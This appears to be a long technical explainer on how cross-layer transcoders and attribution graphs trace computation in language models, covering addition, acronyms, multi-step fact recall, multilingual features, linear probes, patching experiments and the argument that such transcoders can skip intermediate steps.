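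On the prompt "calc: 36+59=", the graph starts with input features, each of which responds to one of the two numbers. Some respond to that number's last digit, some to its exact value and some to its rough size. These feed lookup features, which respond to combinations, such as a first number ending in 6 with a second ending in 9. Lookup features feed sum features, including one for sums ending in 5 and another for sums around 92. Together, these two activate a feature for sums ending in 95. Almost no feature represents the full answer until the very last layers.

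The lookup features are there because of a limit on what one feature can do. Attention brings the two numbers to the equals sign as separate contributions, so a feature's pre-activation for $a + b$ has the form $\alpha(a) + \beta(b) + c$. It follows that

$$z(1,4)+z(2,3)=z(1,3)+z(2,4).$$

A feature for "the sum is 5" would have to exceed its threshold on both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, but then it must also exceed the threshold on at least one of 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, whose sums are 4 and 6. So no single feature can identify the sum directly from the two numbers. A lookup feature for 6 and 9 avoids this problem because it responds to one combination of digits rather than every combination with the same total.

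Ameisen and colleagues point out that the model's own neurons face the same limit if they also apply their nonlinear function to a plain sum of inputs. Gated neurons don't. Let $s = a + b$, and take ReLU as the gate for simplicity. The neuron

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(s-4)\,(6-s)$$

is 1 when $s$ is 5, 0 when $s$ is 4 or 6, and never positive for any other whole number. A CLT trained on a model with such a neuron could reproduce its output only by combining several features, none of which is active for a sum of 5 alone. The intermediate features in the graph would then be steps in the CLT's computation, though the model needs only one neuron.

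The addition features in the Haiku graph also show why it helps to label what a feature reads separately from what it writes. Ameisen and colleagues first took a lookup feature for 6 and 9 to be a feature for sums ending in 5, because they had looked only at ordinary text, where a number ending in 5 tended to follow. The plot over all 10,000 sums showed that the feature reads the digits 6 and 9 and writes in favour of the 5 that their sum ends in.

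The virtual weights, which link features independently of any prompt, suggest that the model also uses these steps for sums other than 36 + 59. Ameisen and colleagues kept only features that were active on at least 10 of the 10,000 problems, which left 2,931 in the 18-layer research model. Most links between these features made sense given what the two features respond to. For example, features that promote numbers ending in 5 received input from lookup features for 6 + 9 and for 7 + 8. The lookup features also promoted the right last digit directly in the output.

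Ameisen and colleagues checked the graph against Haiku itself by reversing the sign of selected features' activations. Suppressing the features for a last digit of 6 disrupted the later last-digit features but left the features for the rough size of the sum mostly intact. The model then answered 98, as if it had kept the tens digit and added 9 to itself for the ones. Suppressing the features for a last digit of 9 gave 91, though, whereas adding 6 to itself in the same way would have given 92. Suppressing the rough-size features disrupted the later rough-size features but left the last-digit features mostly intact.

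This is good evidence that Haiku handles the last digit and the rough size along partly separate paths. It does not show which MLP adds 6 and 9, because the lookup features read at layers where both digits are available at the equals sign and may then write to several MLP outputs.

Feucht and colleagues traced addition in Llama 3.1 8B to 28 neurons in the MLP of layer 18. Shabalin and Piotrowski found features matching these neurons in open per-layer transcoders. Removing the features' contributions cut the model's accuracy on addition from 94.3% to 30.6%. In this case, the features are in the same layer as the neurons the model uses, but establishing that required studying the neurons themselves. A different model may well spread the computation over more layers.

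### From three words to an acronym

The 18-layer model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", and the features in its graph follow a clear order from earlier to later layers. Features for the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" activate at those words. Attention heads carry the output of these features to the end of the prompt, where it activates features that promote a letter in a given position, such as "say _A". These lead to "say DA_" and "say DAG" features, and then to the model's output.

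The "Analytics" features act mostly through "say" features in layer 13 and beyond (the model's layers run from 0 to 17). A decoder vector for layer 15 therefore cannot affect a "say" feature that reads at layer 13, however long the vector is, although it could still affect later features or the output. This is why decoder lengths, which show where a feature writes, must be read alongside the graph to find which of those writes later features or the output use.

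Ameisen and colleagues tested the order by reversing feature activations in the model. Suppressing a word's features weakened the features for its initial letter, and suppressing either "Digital" or "Analytics" changed the activation of "say DA_". The model's output is evidently sensitive to the letters of these words. But each group of word features also has a direct edge to the output, which runs through attention heads and skips the MLPs at the end of the prompt. The model therefore doesn't assemble the whole acronym in layers 13 to 17.

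The word "National" has hardly any influence in the graph, though it supplies the N in the acronym. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it mainly affects which tokens the attention heads attend to, which the graph treats as fixed. If so, the encoders and decoders don't show at which layers an important part of the model's computation happens.

### Dallas, Texas, Austin

Recalling a fact can take two steps. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which it completes with "Austin". The model could first identify the state as Texas and then recall its capital, or it could have memorized an association between Dallas and Austin.

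The graph contains two routes from Dallas to Austin. In one, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, which combine with features for "capital" to activate "say Austin". The other bypasses the "Texas" features. An edge between two features always runs from a lower reading layer to a higher one, so on the first route the "Texas" features read from a higher layer than the "Dallas" features, and "say Austin" reads from a higher layer still.

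Lindsey and colleagues also ran the model on a version of the prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and recorded the California features. They then suppressed the Texas features on the original prompt and activated the California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". Features for places other than US states sometimes had to be activated more strongly.

If the model had used only the memorized link, changing the state should not have produced the matching capital. The experiment therefore supports a real intermediate step in Haiku. It is weaker evidence about depth, because Lindsey and colleagues changed a whole group of Texas features together. The result would be the same whether the model identifies Texas in one MLP or builds it up over several. They also chose this example because the method worked on it. They estimate that their graphs give satisfying insight for about a quarter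 of the prompts they try.

In the 18-layer model's graph for the single-step factual prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", a CLT feature in layer 1, the first layer with an MLP, already responds to the pair "Michael Jordan". Information about both words is therefore available together at that layer. The early features around it are a messy group. Some respond to "Michael", some to other celebrities, and some to Jordan along with unrelated words.

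From there, one path leads through features for basketball to the output. Another starts at the words "plays" and "sport" and makes sports in general more likely as the output. Ameisen and colleagues found that suppressing either the "Michael Jordan" or the "sport" features strongly reduced the model's preference for "basketball" but had much less effect on the other group of features, so the two paths seem to run largely in parallel. Neither the layer 1 feature nor this experiment shows where the model retrieves the fact that Jordan played basketball.

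### Shared and language-specific features

The cases so far follow single prompts or one narrow task. In *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2026) looked across all the features of a multilingual model to find out at what depth it uses the same ones for different languages.

Harrasse and colleagues trained their own models on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese. Four were GPT-2-style models with 12 layers and about 178 million parameters, trained on web text. Another four had 4 layers and were trained on simple children's stories. Within each set of four, English's share of the training data ranged from 90% to 20%, and the other languages split the rest equally. A fifth 12-layer model was trained without English. They trained a CLT with ReLU for each model and also studied Llama 3.2 1B.

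For each feature, they counted the sequences in each language on which it was active. If $p_k$ is the share of language $k$, the feature's multilingual score is the entropy of these shares, scaled to run from 0 to 1:

$$H = -\frac{1}{\ln 5}\sum_{k=1}^{5} p_k \ln p_k .$$

A feature active only on German scores 0, and one equally active on all five languages scores 1. A feature scores about 0.48 if 80% of the sequences it is active on are German and 5% are in each of the other four languages. Harrasse and colleagues averaged the scores in each layer, giving more weight to features that are active more often.

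In the 12-layer models, the average was low in the first layers, rose in the middle and fell again towards the output. The same pattern appeared at every proportion of English and in Llama. In the model trained without English, the peak came in layers 5 and 6, so the shared features don't depend on English being the dominant language. In the 4-layer models, all the layers scored about the same.

These scores describe where features read. A shared feature in layer 5 may write to the output of layer 11, but its contribution there does not count towards layer 11's score. This could exaggerate the fall in the last layers. Shared features from the middle layers may supply the part of a late MLP's output that is common to all languages, leaving only the language-specific part to the late features. The late MLP could still be doing a good deal of language-independent work. Per-layer transcoders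 on the same models would help to show whether the fall reflects the MLPs or the way cross-layer transcoders divide their output among features, because each layer of a per-layer transcoder has to account for its own MLP's full output.

Wendler and colleagues (2024) also found evidence for a late language-specific stage. They used the logit lens, which turns a middle layer's residual stream directly into next-word predictions, and found that middle layers predicted English words before later layers settled on the target language. They did not use a CLT, so cross-layer decoders can't have produced the late stage they observed.

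In the CLTs' late layers, a few features were active on 50 to 100% of the tokens in a language and seemed to mark which language the text was in. Harrasse and colleagues report that these features can be read linearly from early features and token embeddings. The early position of the main sources is more informative than the linearity, because an attribution graph makes every edge linear by design. It suggests that information about which language the text is in stays available in the residual stream while the middle layers use shared features.

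Harrasse and colleagues also intervened on these late features. They set one language's features to zero and added another's, using activations from a translated prompt. The right word in the new language rose substantially in the model's ranking of next words, but moving it to the top usually required changing other features or searching for the right strength. The late language features thus influence the output language but don't control it alone.

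Harrasse and colleagues fine-tuned a model on Arabic, Chinese or German and then adapted its CLT to the changed activations. In each case, the features changed most at the same depth, in the late layers. Arabic also caused difficulties in the early layers, because the tokenizer often splits Arabic words into small fragments. Features up to layer 3 mostly recombined these fragments into words.

Harrasse and colleagues trained only small models. The pattern also appeared in Llama 3.2 1B, which is larger but still much smaller than a commercial model, and they caution that bigger models may have additional mechanisms.

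### When a linear probe finds a concept

Researchers can also use linear probes to look for the layer where a concept appears. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on the residual stream at one layer. It scores a vector $x$ by its dot product $\theta \cdot x$ with a learned direction $\theta$, such as one that separates toxic from harmless text.

In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues trained probes at every layer of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B and used CLTs to trace what produced the probes' scores. For each concept, they marked the layer where the average score on positive examples rose most over the previous layer. In Gemma, with layers numbered 0 to 25, this was layer 22 for toxicity and layer 14 for truthfulness.

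The CLT features that best predicted the toxicity score read from much earlier layers. Most of the signal came from two features in layer 0. One responds to insults about a person's mental capacity, and the other to strong expletives and slurs. For truthfulness, one useful feature reads at layer 9 and responds to place names, and another reads at layer 1 and responds to proper names in academic contexts.

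The two methods can be consistent despite the gap of 22 layers. Texts that contain slurs tend to get high toxicity scores from the probe, so a word detector in layer 0 can predict the score at layer 22. A layer 0 feature in the CLT also has a decoder vector for layer 22, so it can raise the probe's score there without acting through other features. In the model itself, however, layers 1 to 21 may have helped to determine what the MLP in layer 22 writes.

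Palit and colleagues tested whether the features in their graphs affect the probe's scores. They built two graphs for each prompt, one that explains the score and one that explains the next word. In Gemma, removing the features found only in the first graph lowered the average toxicity score from 102.5 to 41.3 and never changed the next word. Removing the features found only in the second graph always changed the next word but left the average score at 101.8.

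The separation was weaker for truthfulness. Removing the features specific to the probe lowered Gemma's score from 41.9 to 29.8 and changed the next word on a quarter of the prompts. In Llama, where the truthfulness score rose most at layer 1, removing the probe's features had almost no effect on the score. Each test removed all the features specific to one graph together, so the results don't show whether the contributions in layer 0 or those near layer 22 mattered more.

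They also built graphs for probes at successive layers and measured the overlap between neighbouring graphs as the number of features in both divided by the number in either. On one representative prompt per concept, the overlap started low, reached about 0.9 somewhere between layers 8 and 12, and stayed there. Palit and colleagues take this as a sign that the core of each circuit forms early and later layers only refine it. But part of the overlap arises because a graph for layer 15 can use every feature available at layer 14, and only one layer's features are new. The same early features can also keep writing to each new layer, so the set of features could stay stable even if the MLPs compute something new at every layer.

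## Testing traced paths by changing features

An attribution graph describes the local replacement model, which matches the original model on one prompt but may reach the same output by different steps. To test whether the original model takes the steps in the graph, a researcher changes a feature's activation in the original model and checks whether later features and the output change as the graph implies. This is fairly simple with per-layer transcoders, because each feature writes to one MLP output. It is harder with a CLT, because a feature writes to many MLP outputs, and some of these may depend on others in the original model.

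### Counting an effect twice

One way to remove a feature is to run the model and subtract what the feature writes at each layer. Ameisen and colleagues warn that this can count the feature's effect twice. If the MLP in layer 3 responds to what the MLP in layer 2 wrote, the change at layer 2 already alters the output of layer 3. Subtracting the feature's decoder vector at layer 3 then alters that output again.

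For example, suppose a model has three layers and no attention, and only one direction of the residual stream matters. The first MLP writes 1 along this direction, and each later MLP adds half of what is already there, so the three outputs are 1, 0.5 and 0.75. A CLT can reproduce all three with a single feature with an activation of 1 and decoder vectors of these lengths. The table gives the total along the direction after each layer.

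| After layer | Original model | Subtracting at every layer | Constrained patching up to layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 2.25 | −1.5 | 0 |

Subtracting at every layer overshoots. The first subtraction leaves nothing after layer 1, so the second MLP writes nothing, but the researcher still subtracts 0.5, which leaves −0.5. The third MLP amplifies this negative value, and subtracting another 0.75 brings the total to −1.5.

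The same method would have worked if the later MLPs had responded to something else in the stream instead of one another. They would still have written 0.5 and 0.75, and the subtractions would have cancelled these exactly. So whether the simple method is safe depends on whether the layers that a feature covers work in sequence or in parallel, which cannot be determined from the CLT.

A researcher could also change only what the feature writes to one layer. But an edge in the graph adds up what the source feature writes to several layers, so this would test only part of the edge.

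### Constrained patching

Ameisen and colleagues avoid double counting by working out the altered MLP outputs before they run the altered model. They call the method constrained patching. To change one feature with activation $a$, it takes four steps:

1. Run the original model on the prompt and record every MLP output $y^k$ and every attention pattern.
2. Choose a steering factor $M$, which multiplies the feature's activation, and an end layer $E$. For each layer $k$ from the feature's own layer to $E$, compute the altered output once, with $w^k$ as the feature's decoder vector for that layer:

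$$y_{\text{new}}^{k} = y^{k} + (M-1)\,a\,w^{k}.$$

3. Run the model again with the recorded attention patterns. Up to layer $E$, ignore what the MLPs compute and insert the altered outputs, or the recorded ones in layers before the feature's own.
4. After layer $E$, let the MLPs compute their outputs as usual.

A factor of 1 leaves the feature unchanged, 0 removes it, and −1 reverses its sign. In the three-layer example, $M = 0$ and $E = 3$ make the altered output 0 in every layer, whether the layers work in sequence or in parallel. The method starts from the model's own MLP outputs, so it keeps whatever the CLT failed to reconstruct.

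The experiment doesn't change the feature's decoder vectors beyond the end layer, so it doesn't measure the feature's whole effect. Moving the end layer to the top of the model would include all the decoder vectors, but it would also fix every MLP output in advance, so the model could not respond to the change at all.

Fixing the outputs also hides effects inside the range. Suppose a researcher changes a layer 1 feature with an end layer of 5, and this weakens a layer 3 feature. In the unaltered model, a weaker layer 3 feature might come with different MLP outputs in layers 4 and 5. Here the researcher fixed those outputs at the start, so they can't change. The measured activation of the layer 3 feature falls, but some or all of the consequences never occur.

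The acronym prompt shows how much the end layer matters. Its "Analytics" features act mostly through "say" features in layer 13 and beyond, and an intervention whose range includes the "say" features prevents them from having any effect. Ameisen and colleagues therefore expected the effect of suppressing the "Analytics" features to level off before layer 13 and to shrink as the end layer moved further up. They steered each "Analytics" feature in the negative direction by a factor of 10 for a series of end layers. As expected, the interventions were most effective when they ended before the layers with the "say" features.

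### Iterative patching

Iterative patching instead lets features inside the range change in response to the intervention. The researcher changes a feature in layer 1, recomputes the features in layer 2 from the altered residual stream, uses their new activations to recompute layer 3, and so on to the end of the range. The resulting residual stream then goes back into the original model, which computes the remaining layers. This includes knock-on effects, and features that were inactive on the original prompt can become active.

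However, iterative patching encodes and decodes the stream again at each layer, so errors can cascade. The knock-on effects inside the range also come from the CLT's features, not the model's MLPs, so if the CLT has learned a different mechanism from the model's, iterative patching will follow the CLT's up to the end of the range. Ameisen and colleagues prefer constrained patching for checking a graph because it changes the model more precisely.

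### What a successful test shows

Suppose that, according to the graph, feature A excites B, B excites C, and C makes some word more likely. A researcher suppresses A, and B becomes weaker. With attention frozen, this result is close to guaranteed, so it does little to confirm the edge from A to B. The researcher calculated that edge from A's decoder vectors, the attention patterns and B's encoder vector, and the experiment applies the same vectors and patterns again. If the end layer is the layer where B reads, the direct effect must agree with the edge, because the researcher has set every MLP output that B can read.

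The two-layer example from earlier shows this. The edge from $f_1$ to $g$ is 1, and $g$ has a pre-activation of 2. Removing $f_1$ with an end layer of 1 changes the first MLP's output from $(1, 0)$ to $(0, 0)$. Feature $g$ then reads $(2, 1)$ instead of $(3, 1)$, and its pre-activation falls to 1. This drop equals the size of the edge and doesn't depend on what the second MLP computes.

In the version of the example where the second MLP multiplies the first entry of its input by 5/6, removing $f_1$ lowers the second entry of its output from 2.5 to about 1.67. In the CLT, $f_1$ contributes 2 to that entry, so a researcher might expect it to fall to 0.5. With an end layer of 2 it would fall to 0.5, but only because the researcher had subtracted the 2 directly.

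The main evidence for a path from A through B to C is that C and the output change as expected when A is suppressed. For the addition "36+59", a drop in the lookup features after suppressing the last digit 6 is weak evidence, and the changes in the sum features and the answer are stronger evidence. Ameisen and colleagues also suppressed the lookup features for 6 and 9 directly, and the model's answers spread over a range of about 5, as one would expect if the model had lost the last digit but kept the rough size of the sum.

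In the acronym example, reversing the features for "Group" cut the probability of "DAG" from 99% to 1%. The most likely output became "ADA", at 85%, followed by "DAM" and "DAN". All three contain the letters from "Digital" and "Analytics" but not the G, a pattern that general damage to the model would be unlikely to produce.

A failed test is harder to interpret. If two mechanisms contribute to an answer in parallel, removing one may barely change the answer even though the model uses it. Ameisen and colleagues therefore don't require a mechanism to be necessary for the output before they count it as real.

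Freezing the attention patterns also prevents some effects entirely. On a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, Ameisen and colleagues activated three "correct answer" features on option C, and the model answered "C". When they froze the attention patterns, the same activation did not change the model's answer. A standard constrained patching experiment would not have shown the features' role, because it keeps the patterns fixed.

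### How well the graphs predict effects

The case studies test a few selected paths. For a broader check, Ameisen and colleagues took 20 prompts and removed every feature in each graph, one at a time, using constrained patching over the feature's own layer and the next two. They compared the relative change in each later feature's activation with the removed feature's influence in the graph. The Spearman correlation, which compares rankings, was 0.72. Few pairs had a large influence but no measured effect, or the reverse.

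This is good evidence that the graphs pick out the right features to look at. It is weaker evidence about mechanisms, partly because the correlation ignores signs, so a feature that excites its target counts the same as one that inhibits it equally strongly. The patching range also guarantees some of the agreement, because any target up to three layers after the source reads only MLP outputs that the researcher has set, and so can show only the direct effect.

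The same kind of experiment supports the use of influence for pruning. Ameisen and colleagues measured how much removing each feature changed the next-token probabilities. Influence over all paths predicted the size of this change better than the direct edge to the output did, and both predicted it better than the feature's activation.

A stricter test compares the whole local replacement model with the original. Ameisen and colleagues altered both models at one token position and recorded how activations in later layers changed. They either changed an earlier feature, added a feature's encoder vector to the residual stream, or added a random vector. They consider changing a feature the most realistic test, since random vectors may fall in directions the model hardly uses, and the replacement model is most sensitive to changes along encoder vectors.

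One layer later, the changes in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalized squared error of about 0.4. In the more detailed results for the 10-million-feature CLT, the similarity was between 0.6 and 0.8, depending on the layer and the kind of alteration.

The two measures are related. If the change in the replacement model is $k$ times as long as the change in the original, and the cosine similarity is $\cos\varphi$, the squared error relative to the original's change is

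$$1 + k^2 - 2k\cos\varphi .$$

With a similarity of 0.8 and changes of equal length, the error is 0.4. A replacement model that showed no change would have an error of 1. If the replacement model's change still had a similarity of 0.8 but were twice as long as it should be, the error would be 1.8, which is worse than predicting no change.

When a feature is changed, the effects in the local replacement model gradually drift in direction from those in the original model over later layers. Their sizes can become very wrong. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that frozen normalization causes the size errors. In the original model, a change that makes the residual stream longer also increases the number that normalization divides by, which dampens the change. The local replacement model keeps dividing by the number from before the change, so it lacks this dampening.

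Larger CLTs reconstruct the MLP outputs more accurately, but their responses to changes matched the model's slightly less well in direction and had worse errors in size. More accurate reconstruction therefore does not guarantee that a CLT responds to changes as the model does.

The earlier comparison of CLTs with per-layer transcoders came from this test. The squared error depends on the size of the initial change, so Ameisen and colleagues changed a layer 5 feature by the amount needed to change layer 6 by a fixed proportion. Per-layer transcoders had lower error at first, but with the largest dictionaries their error grew slightly faster than that of CLTs. CLTs therefore have at most a small advantage in faithfulness, and only over longer distances.

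### Choices that favour the graph

These measurements seem at odds with the case studies, where interventions mostly had the expected effects. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge the tension and describe the validation in their case studies as very coarse. Three of their choices make it easier for the interventions to succeed.

Changing a whole group of features at once can have the expected effect even if the graph is wrong about several of those features or the links between them. Open tools make such tests easy to run. The interface that Draye and colleagues built lets users define clusters and change all their features together, and the *circuit-tracer* library computes the effects.

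A large enough change to any group of features might disturb the output, so a control is useful. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) uses a random set with the same number of features in each layer as the group being tested, drawn from outside all the groups that correspond to a concept. If changing the random set affects the answer just as much, the original result provides little evidence about the concept.

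Choosing the end layer after seeing the results also makes the reported effect larger. For each group in the acronym study, Ameisen and colleagues used the end layer that lowered the correct answer's score the most. This choice matters less when the graph already implies where the effect should peak, as it did for "Analytics".

They also used strong steering factors. Setting a feature to zero often wasn't enough to change the answer, so they usually reversed its sign. In the patching formula, a factor of −1 subtracts twice what the feature originally wrote. For the "say _A" group, which consists of a single feature, a factor of −1 had only a minor effect on the output, but a factor of −5, which subtracts six times the original amount, did have an effect. When they added a feature that had been inactive on the prompt, they often set it well above its typical activation.

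Ameisen and colleagues suspect that such strong changes are necessary because the experiments capture a mechanism only partly, even when the features play the role that the graph assigns them. For example, constrained patching leaves a feature's later decoder vectors unchanged. The researchers also think that a single feature is often only one of several contributors to a step, and that parts of the model that were inactive at first may compensate for a change.

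These explanations are plausible, but a feature would also need a strong push if it mattered less than the graph implies, so an answer that changes only at −5 is consistent with both. The correlation of 0.72 is better evidence on this point, because it comes from setting single features to zero over the same range of layers each time.

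## How a cross-layer transcoder can skip steps the model takes

Interventions can test only the steps in an attribution graph, not those the CLT has left out. Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, argue that the usual training loss encourages such omissions. For example, if features A produce features B in the model, and B produce C, the CLT's graph may show A producing C directly, with B contributing nothing. The CLT's output is still right, even though its graph is missing a step.

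The loss is low when the CLT reconstructs accurately with few active features, whether or not it follows the model's own steps. A wide, shallow network can often approximate a deep one, and a CLT can act as a very wide, shallow network because its early features write to every later layer.

Training can favor a shallow approximation over the true intermediate features, even though the approximation usually needs many more units. This is because the sparsity penalty depends on the features that are active on a token, not on the size of the dictionary. Lange and colleagues add that once an early feature is active, having it write to more layers increases the penalty very little.

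### The price of another decoder vector

Take a feature with activation $a$ and $N$ decoder vectors, each of length $r$. The penalty uses their joined length, so the quantity inside the tanh grows only with the square root of $N$. If $N$ separate features did the same work, each would pay in full:

$$\text{one feature: } a\sqrt{N r^2} = a r\sqrt{N}, \qquad N \text{ features: } N a r .$$

The tanh widens the gap, because the penalty on a single feature cannot exceed $\lambda$. The table assumes $ar = 1$ and $c = 1$.

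| Layers written to, N | Joined length × activation | Penalty on one feature | Penalty on N features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.76λ | 0.76λ |
| 4 | 2 | 0.96λ | 3.05λ |
| 9 | 3 | 1.00λ | 6.85λ |
| 25 | 5 | 1.00λ | 19.04λ |

TopK adds no penalty for the extra vectors. Cross-Layer TopK ranks a feature higher for having them, because the feature's score includes the length of its concatenated vectors.

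The same pressure merges a chain of Copenhagen features into one. The loss does not distinguish between a concept that several layers write repeatedly and a concept that one layer computes and the next turns into something else.

### A two-step computation with known steps

To show that skipping can happen, Lange and colleagues set the weights of a small model by hand. It computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where XOR is true if exactly one of its two inputs is true. Each input is +1 for true or −1 for false, so there are 16 possible inputs. The model has two MLP layers and no attention. Four neurons in layer 1 detect the ways in which an XOR can be true:

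$$\begin{aligned} e &= \mathrm{ReLU}(a-b-1), & f &= \mathrm{ReLU}(b-a-1), \\ g &= \mathrm{ReLU}(c-d-1), & h &= \mathrm{ReLU}(d-c-1). \end{aligned}$$

A single neuron in layer 2 combines them:

$$i = \mathrm{ReLU}(e+f+g+h-1).$$

If both XORs are true, two of the four neurons have the value 1 and $i = 1$. Otherwise $i = 0$. Each of the nine values, from $a$ to $i$, has its own direction in the residual stream, so there is no superposition.

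They then trained a JumpReLU CLT with 32 features per layer on all 16 inputs. With enough sparsity pressure, it reconstructed both layers perfectly using about two active features in layer 1 and none in layer 2. Eight layer 1 features survived training. Four correspond to the input combinations that make the whole expression true, and they write the outputs of both layers directly. The other four each detect that one of the XORs is false and cancel the matching intermediate values.

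Per-layer transcoders trained on the same model also reconstructed it perfectly, but they kept the second step. Their layer 2 encoder read only the directions of $e$, $f$, $g$ and $h$, and a layer 2 feature was active only if the expression was true.

Comparing two simple dictionaries shows why a CLT might learn to skip steps. The two-step dictionary has one feature for each of the model's five neurons. The lookup dictionary has no layer 2 features, only a layer 1 feature for each of the 12 inputs on which at least one XOR is true. The feature for $(1, -1, 1, -1)$, for example, computes $a-b+c-d$, which is 4 on that input and at most 2 on any other, so with a threshold of 3 it is active only on that input. Decoder weights of ¼ then give the correct values of $e$ and $g$ in layer 1 and of $i$ in layer 2.

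| Input | Number of inputs | Active features, two-step | Active features, lookup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both XORs true | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| One XOR true | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| Neither true | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | | 1.25 | 0.75 |

Both dictionaries reconstruct all 16 inputs exactly. With $c = 1$, the average tanh penalty is about $0.95\lambda$ for the two-step dictionary and $0.62\lambda$ for the lookup dictionary, so the dictionary that skips a step has the lower loss.

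The trained CLT has more active features than either, about two per input. The counts aren't strictly comparable, because the experiment standardized the activations, which changes what a value of zero means. Still, the experiment by itself shows only that training can end in a solution that skips a step, not that this solution had a lower penalty than a two-step one.

Per-layer transcoders have to keep some feature in layer 2, since nothing else can write $i$, but their architecture doesn't force that feature to read $e$ through $h$. The original inputs are still in the residual stream, so four layer 2 features could have detected the four true combinations directly, although they didn't in this experiment.

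### How much the toy model shows

Lange and colleagues concede that a model with 16 possible inputs may not represent what happens in language models. A full lookup table for 4 binary inputs has 16 entries, but one for 40 has about a trillion, so a CLT for a real model might have to learn intermediate features. But it can lower its loss without covering every possible input. A few phrases that are common in the training text would be enough to make some shortcuts worthwhile.

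When the work appeared on the forum LessWrong in February 2026, one commenter asked for a test on inputs that the CLT had not seen in training, such as numbers between −1 and +1. The lookup dictionary above would fail this test. On the input $(1, -1, 0.55, -0.55)$, the model gives $e = 1$, $g = 0.1$ and $i = 0.1$. The lookup feature activates at 3.1, just above its threshold, and writes 0.775 for all three. A two-step dictionary with a threshold of 1.5 for every feature gives $e = 1$ and zero for the others, which is much closer to the model's values.

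The commenter cared about an unfaithful circuit only if it led to wrong predictions about new inputs, but Lange and colleagues want a circuit to describe the model's steps even when a different method would give the same answers. In their example, one model might multiply by repeated addition and another by the method taught in school. The two could agree on every input, so tests of the output alone would miss the difference. That difference matters to someone who wants to know whether a model works out an answer or recalls it.

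### Early layers in GPT-2 and Gemma

If CLTs skip steps in real models, they should have more active features in early layers than in late ones. Lange and colleagues tested this on GPT-2 small with CLTs and per-layer transcoders of 10,000 features per layer, trained on 100 million tokens. They tuned both to about 12 to 15 active features per layer on average. The CLT's first layer often had more than three times as many active features as its later layers, while the per-layer transcoders had similar numbers at every depth.

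They had also trained the per-layer transcoders jointly, with one loss summed over all layers. This makes it unlikely that the imbalance comes from joint training or from the activations. But the imbalance is a poor test of skipping, since legitimate merging should also move features to earlier layers. If one early feature replaces a chain of seven, six features disappear from later layers and no distinct step is lost.

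Not every CLT has this imbalance toward the first layer, either. In Qwen3-8B-Base, Cross-Layer TopK assigned most of its features to the middle layers. The two experiments used different models and activation rules, so their results don't contradict each other.

For Gemma 2 2B, the researchers looked at attribution graphs. They compared an open CLT with per-layer transcoders from Google DeepMind's earlier Gemma Scope collection, on memorized passages, prompts they had written themselves and sentences from the internet. (They give the number of prompts as 60 in one place and 45 in another.) For each layer $n$, they calculated what share of the positive contributions to the top output token came from features in that layer or an earlier one:

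$$C(n) = \frac{\sum_{\ell \le n}\sum_{e \in E_{\ell}} w_e}{\sum_{\ell}\sum_{e \in E_{\ell}} w_e},$$

where $E_{\ell}$ is the set of positive edges from features in layer $\ell$ and $w_e$ is the weight of an edge.

With the per-layer transcoders, the share grew roughly in a straight line through the model. With the CLT, nearly all of it came from the first two layers. However, the formula assigns each contribution to the layer where the feature reads, so a first-layer feature that writes to the last MLP output counts toward the first layer. The two dictionaries also came from different groups with different training recipes, so this comparison is less well controlled than the one on GPT-2.

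### Two explanations of one word

The two tools differ most concretely on the MIT license, a short legal text found in many software projects. After the words "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or", Gemma 2 2B predicts "sell". Lange and colleagues asked whether the model only recalls the license or also uses its general knowledge of grammar.

With per-layer transcoders, they found two groups of late features on the word "or". One promotes forms of "sell", including "sold", "selling" and "sale". The other is active on lists of present-tense verbs and promotes more present-tense verbs, such as "edit", "build" and "bake". Together, the two groups make "sell" almost certain. In this account, the model uses its ordinary grammar throughout, and a small amount of memorization selects the right verb.

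The CLT graph also has a feature that promotes forms of "sell" and one that is active on the commas of this particular list. However, these features get most of their input directly from features in the first two layers, which either identify single tokens or are active almost everywhere. The researchers found no counterpart to the present-tense features. If the graph is taken at face value, the model retrieves the license from memory without using general grammar.

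To check that the present-tense features weren't specific to the license, the researchers generated 20 prompts with lists of present-tense verbs and 20 controls. The features were active in the expected places on 11 of the 20 prompts and on none of the controls. Steering them by a factor of −0.7 on the license changed the model's prediction from "sell" to "selling". On an invented license with a similar list, the same intervention shifted the prediction toward words like "publishing" and "printing".

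This is good evidence that Gemma is sensitive to these directions on more than one text, but weaker evidence that it computes the feature the way the per-layer graph shows. The features act close to the output and promote present-tense forms, so pushing against them should favour other forms regardless of what usually activates them. The features also missed 9 of the 20 lists.

Lange and colleagues acknowledge that the CLT might be right. Gemma may retrieve the license by a shallow lookup, and the intermediate structure may be an artifact of the per-layer transcoders. They can't tell which is correct because the circuit for the license isn't independently known. One commenter concluded more narrowly that this CLT had missed one feature in one case.

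That caution is reasonable, because results can vary widely between CLTs. *Planning or Improvisation* (2026) tests whether steering CLT features can redirect how open models continue a poem. The best ratio of steered to normal probability for the target word varied by more than six orders of magnitude, and the ranking depended on the CLTs rather than the models. Steering raised the target's probability to between 0.48 and 0.85 with one family of CLTs, but never above 0.000005 with another. A feature missing from one CLT could therefore be present in another trained on the same model.

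### Cutting the link between two layers

When a CLT feature covers two layers, a direct test would check in the model itself whether the second MLP depends on what the first one wrote. Removing a neuron from the second MLP can't show this, because the output would get worse whether or not the second MLP depends on the first.

Lange and colleagues propose removing only the interaction. Let $u$ be the part of the first MLP's output that belongs to the feature in question. The researcher subtracts $u$ from what the second MLP reads but leaves it in the residual stream for everything else:

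$$y^{2}_{\text{cut}} = \mathrm{MLP}^2\bigl(x^2 - u\bigr).$$

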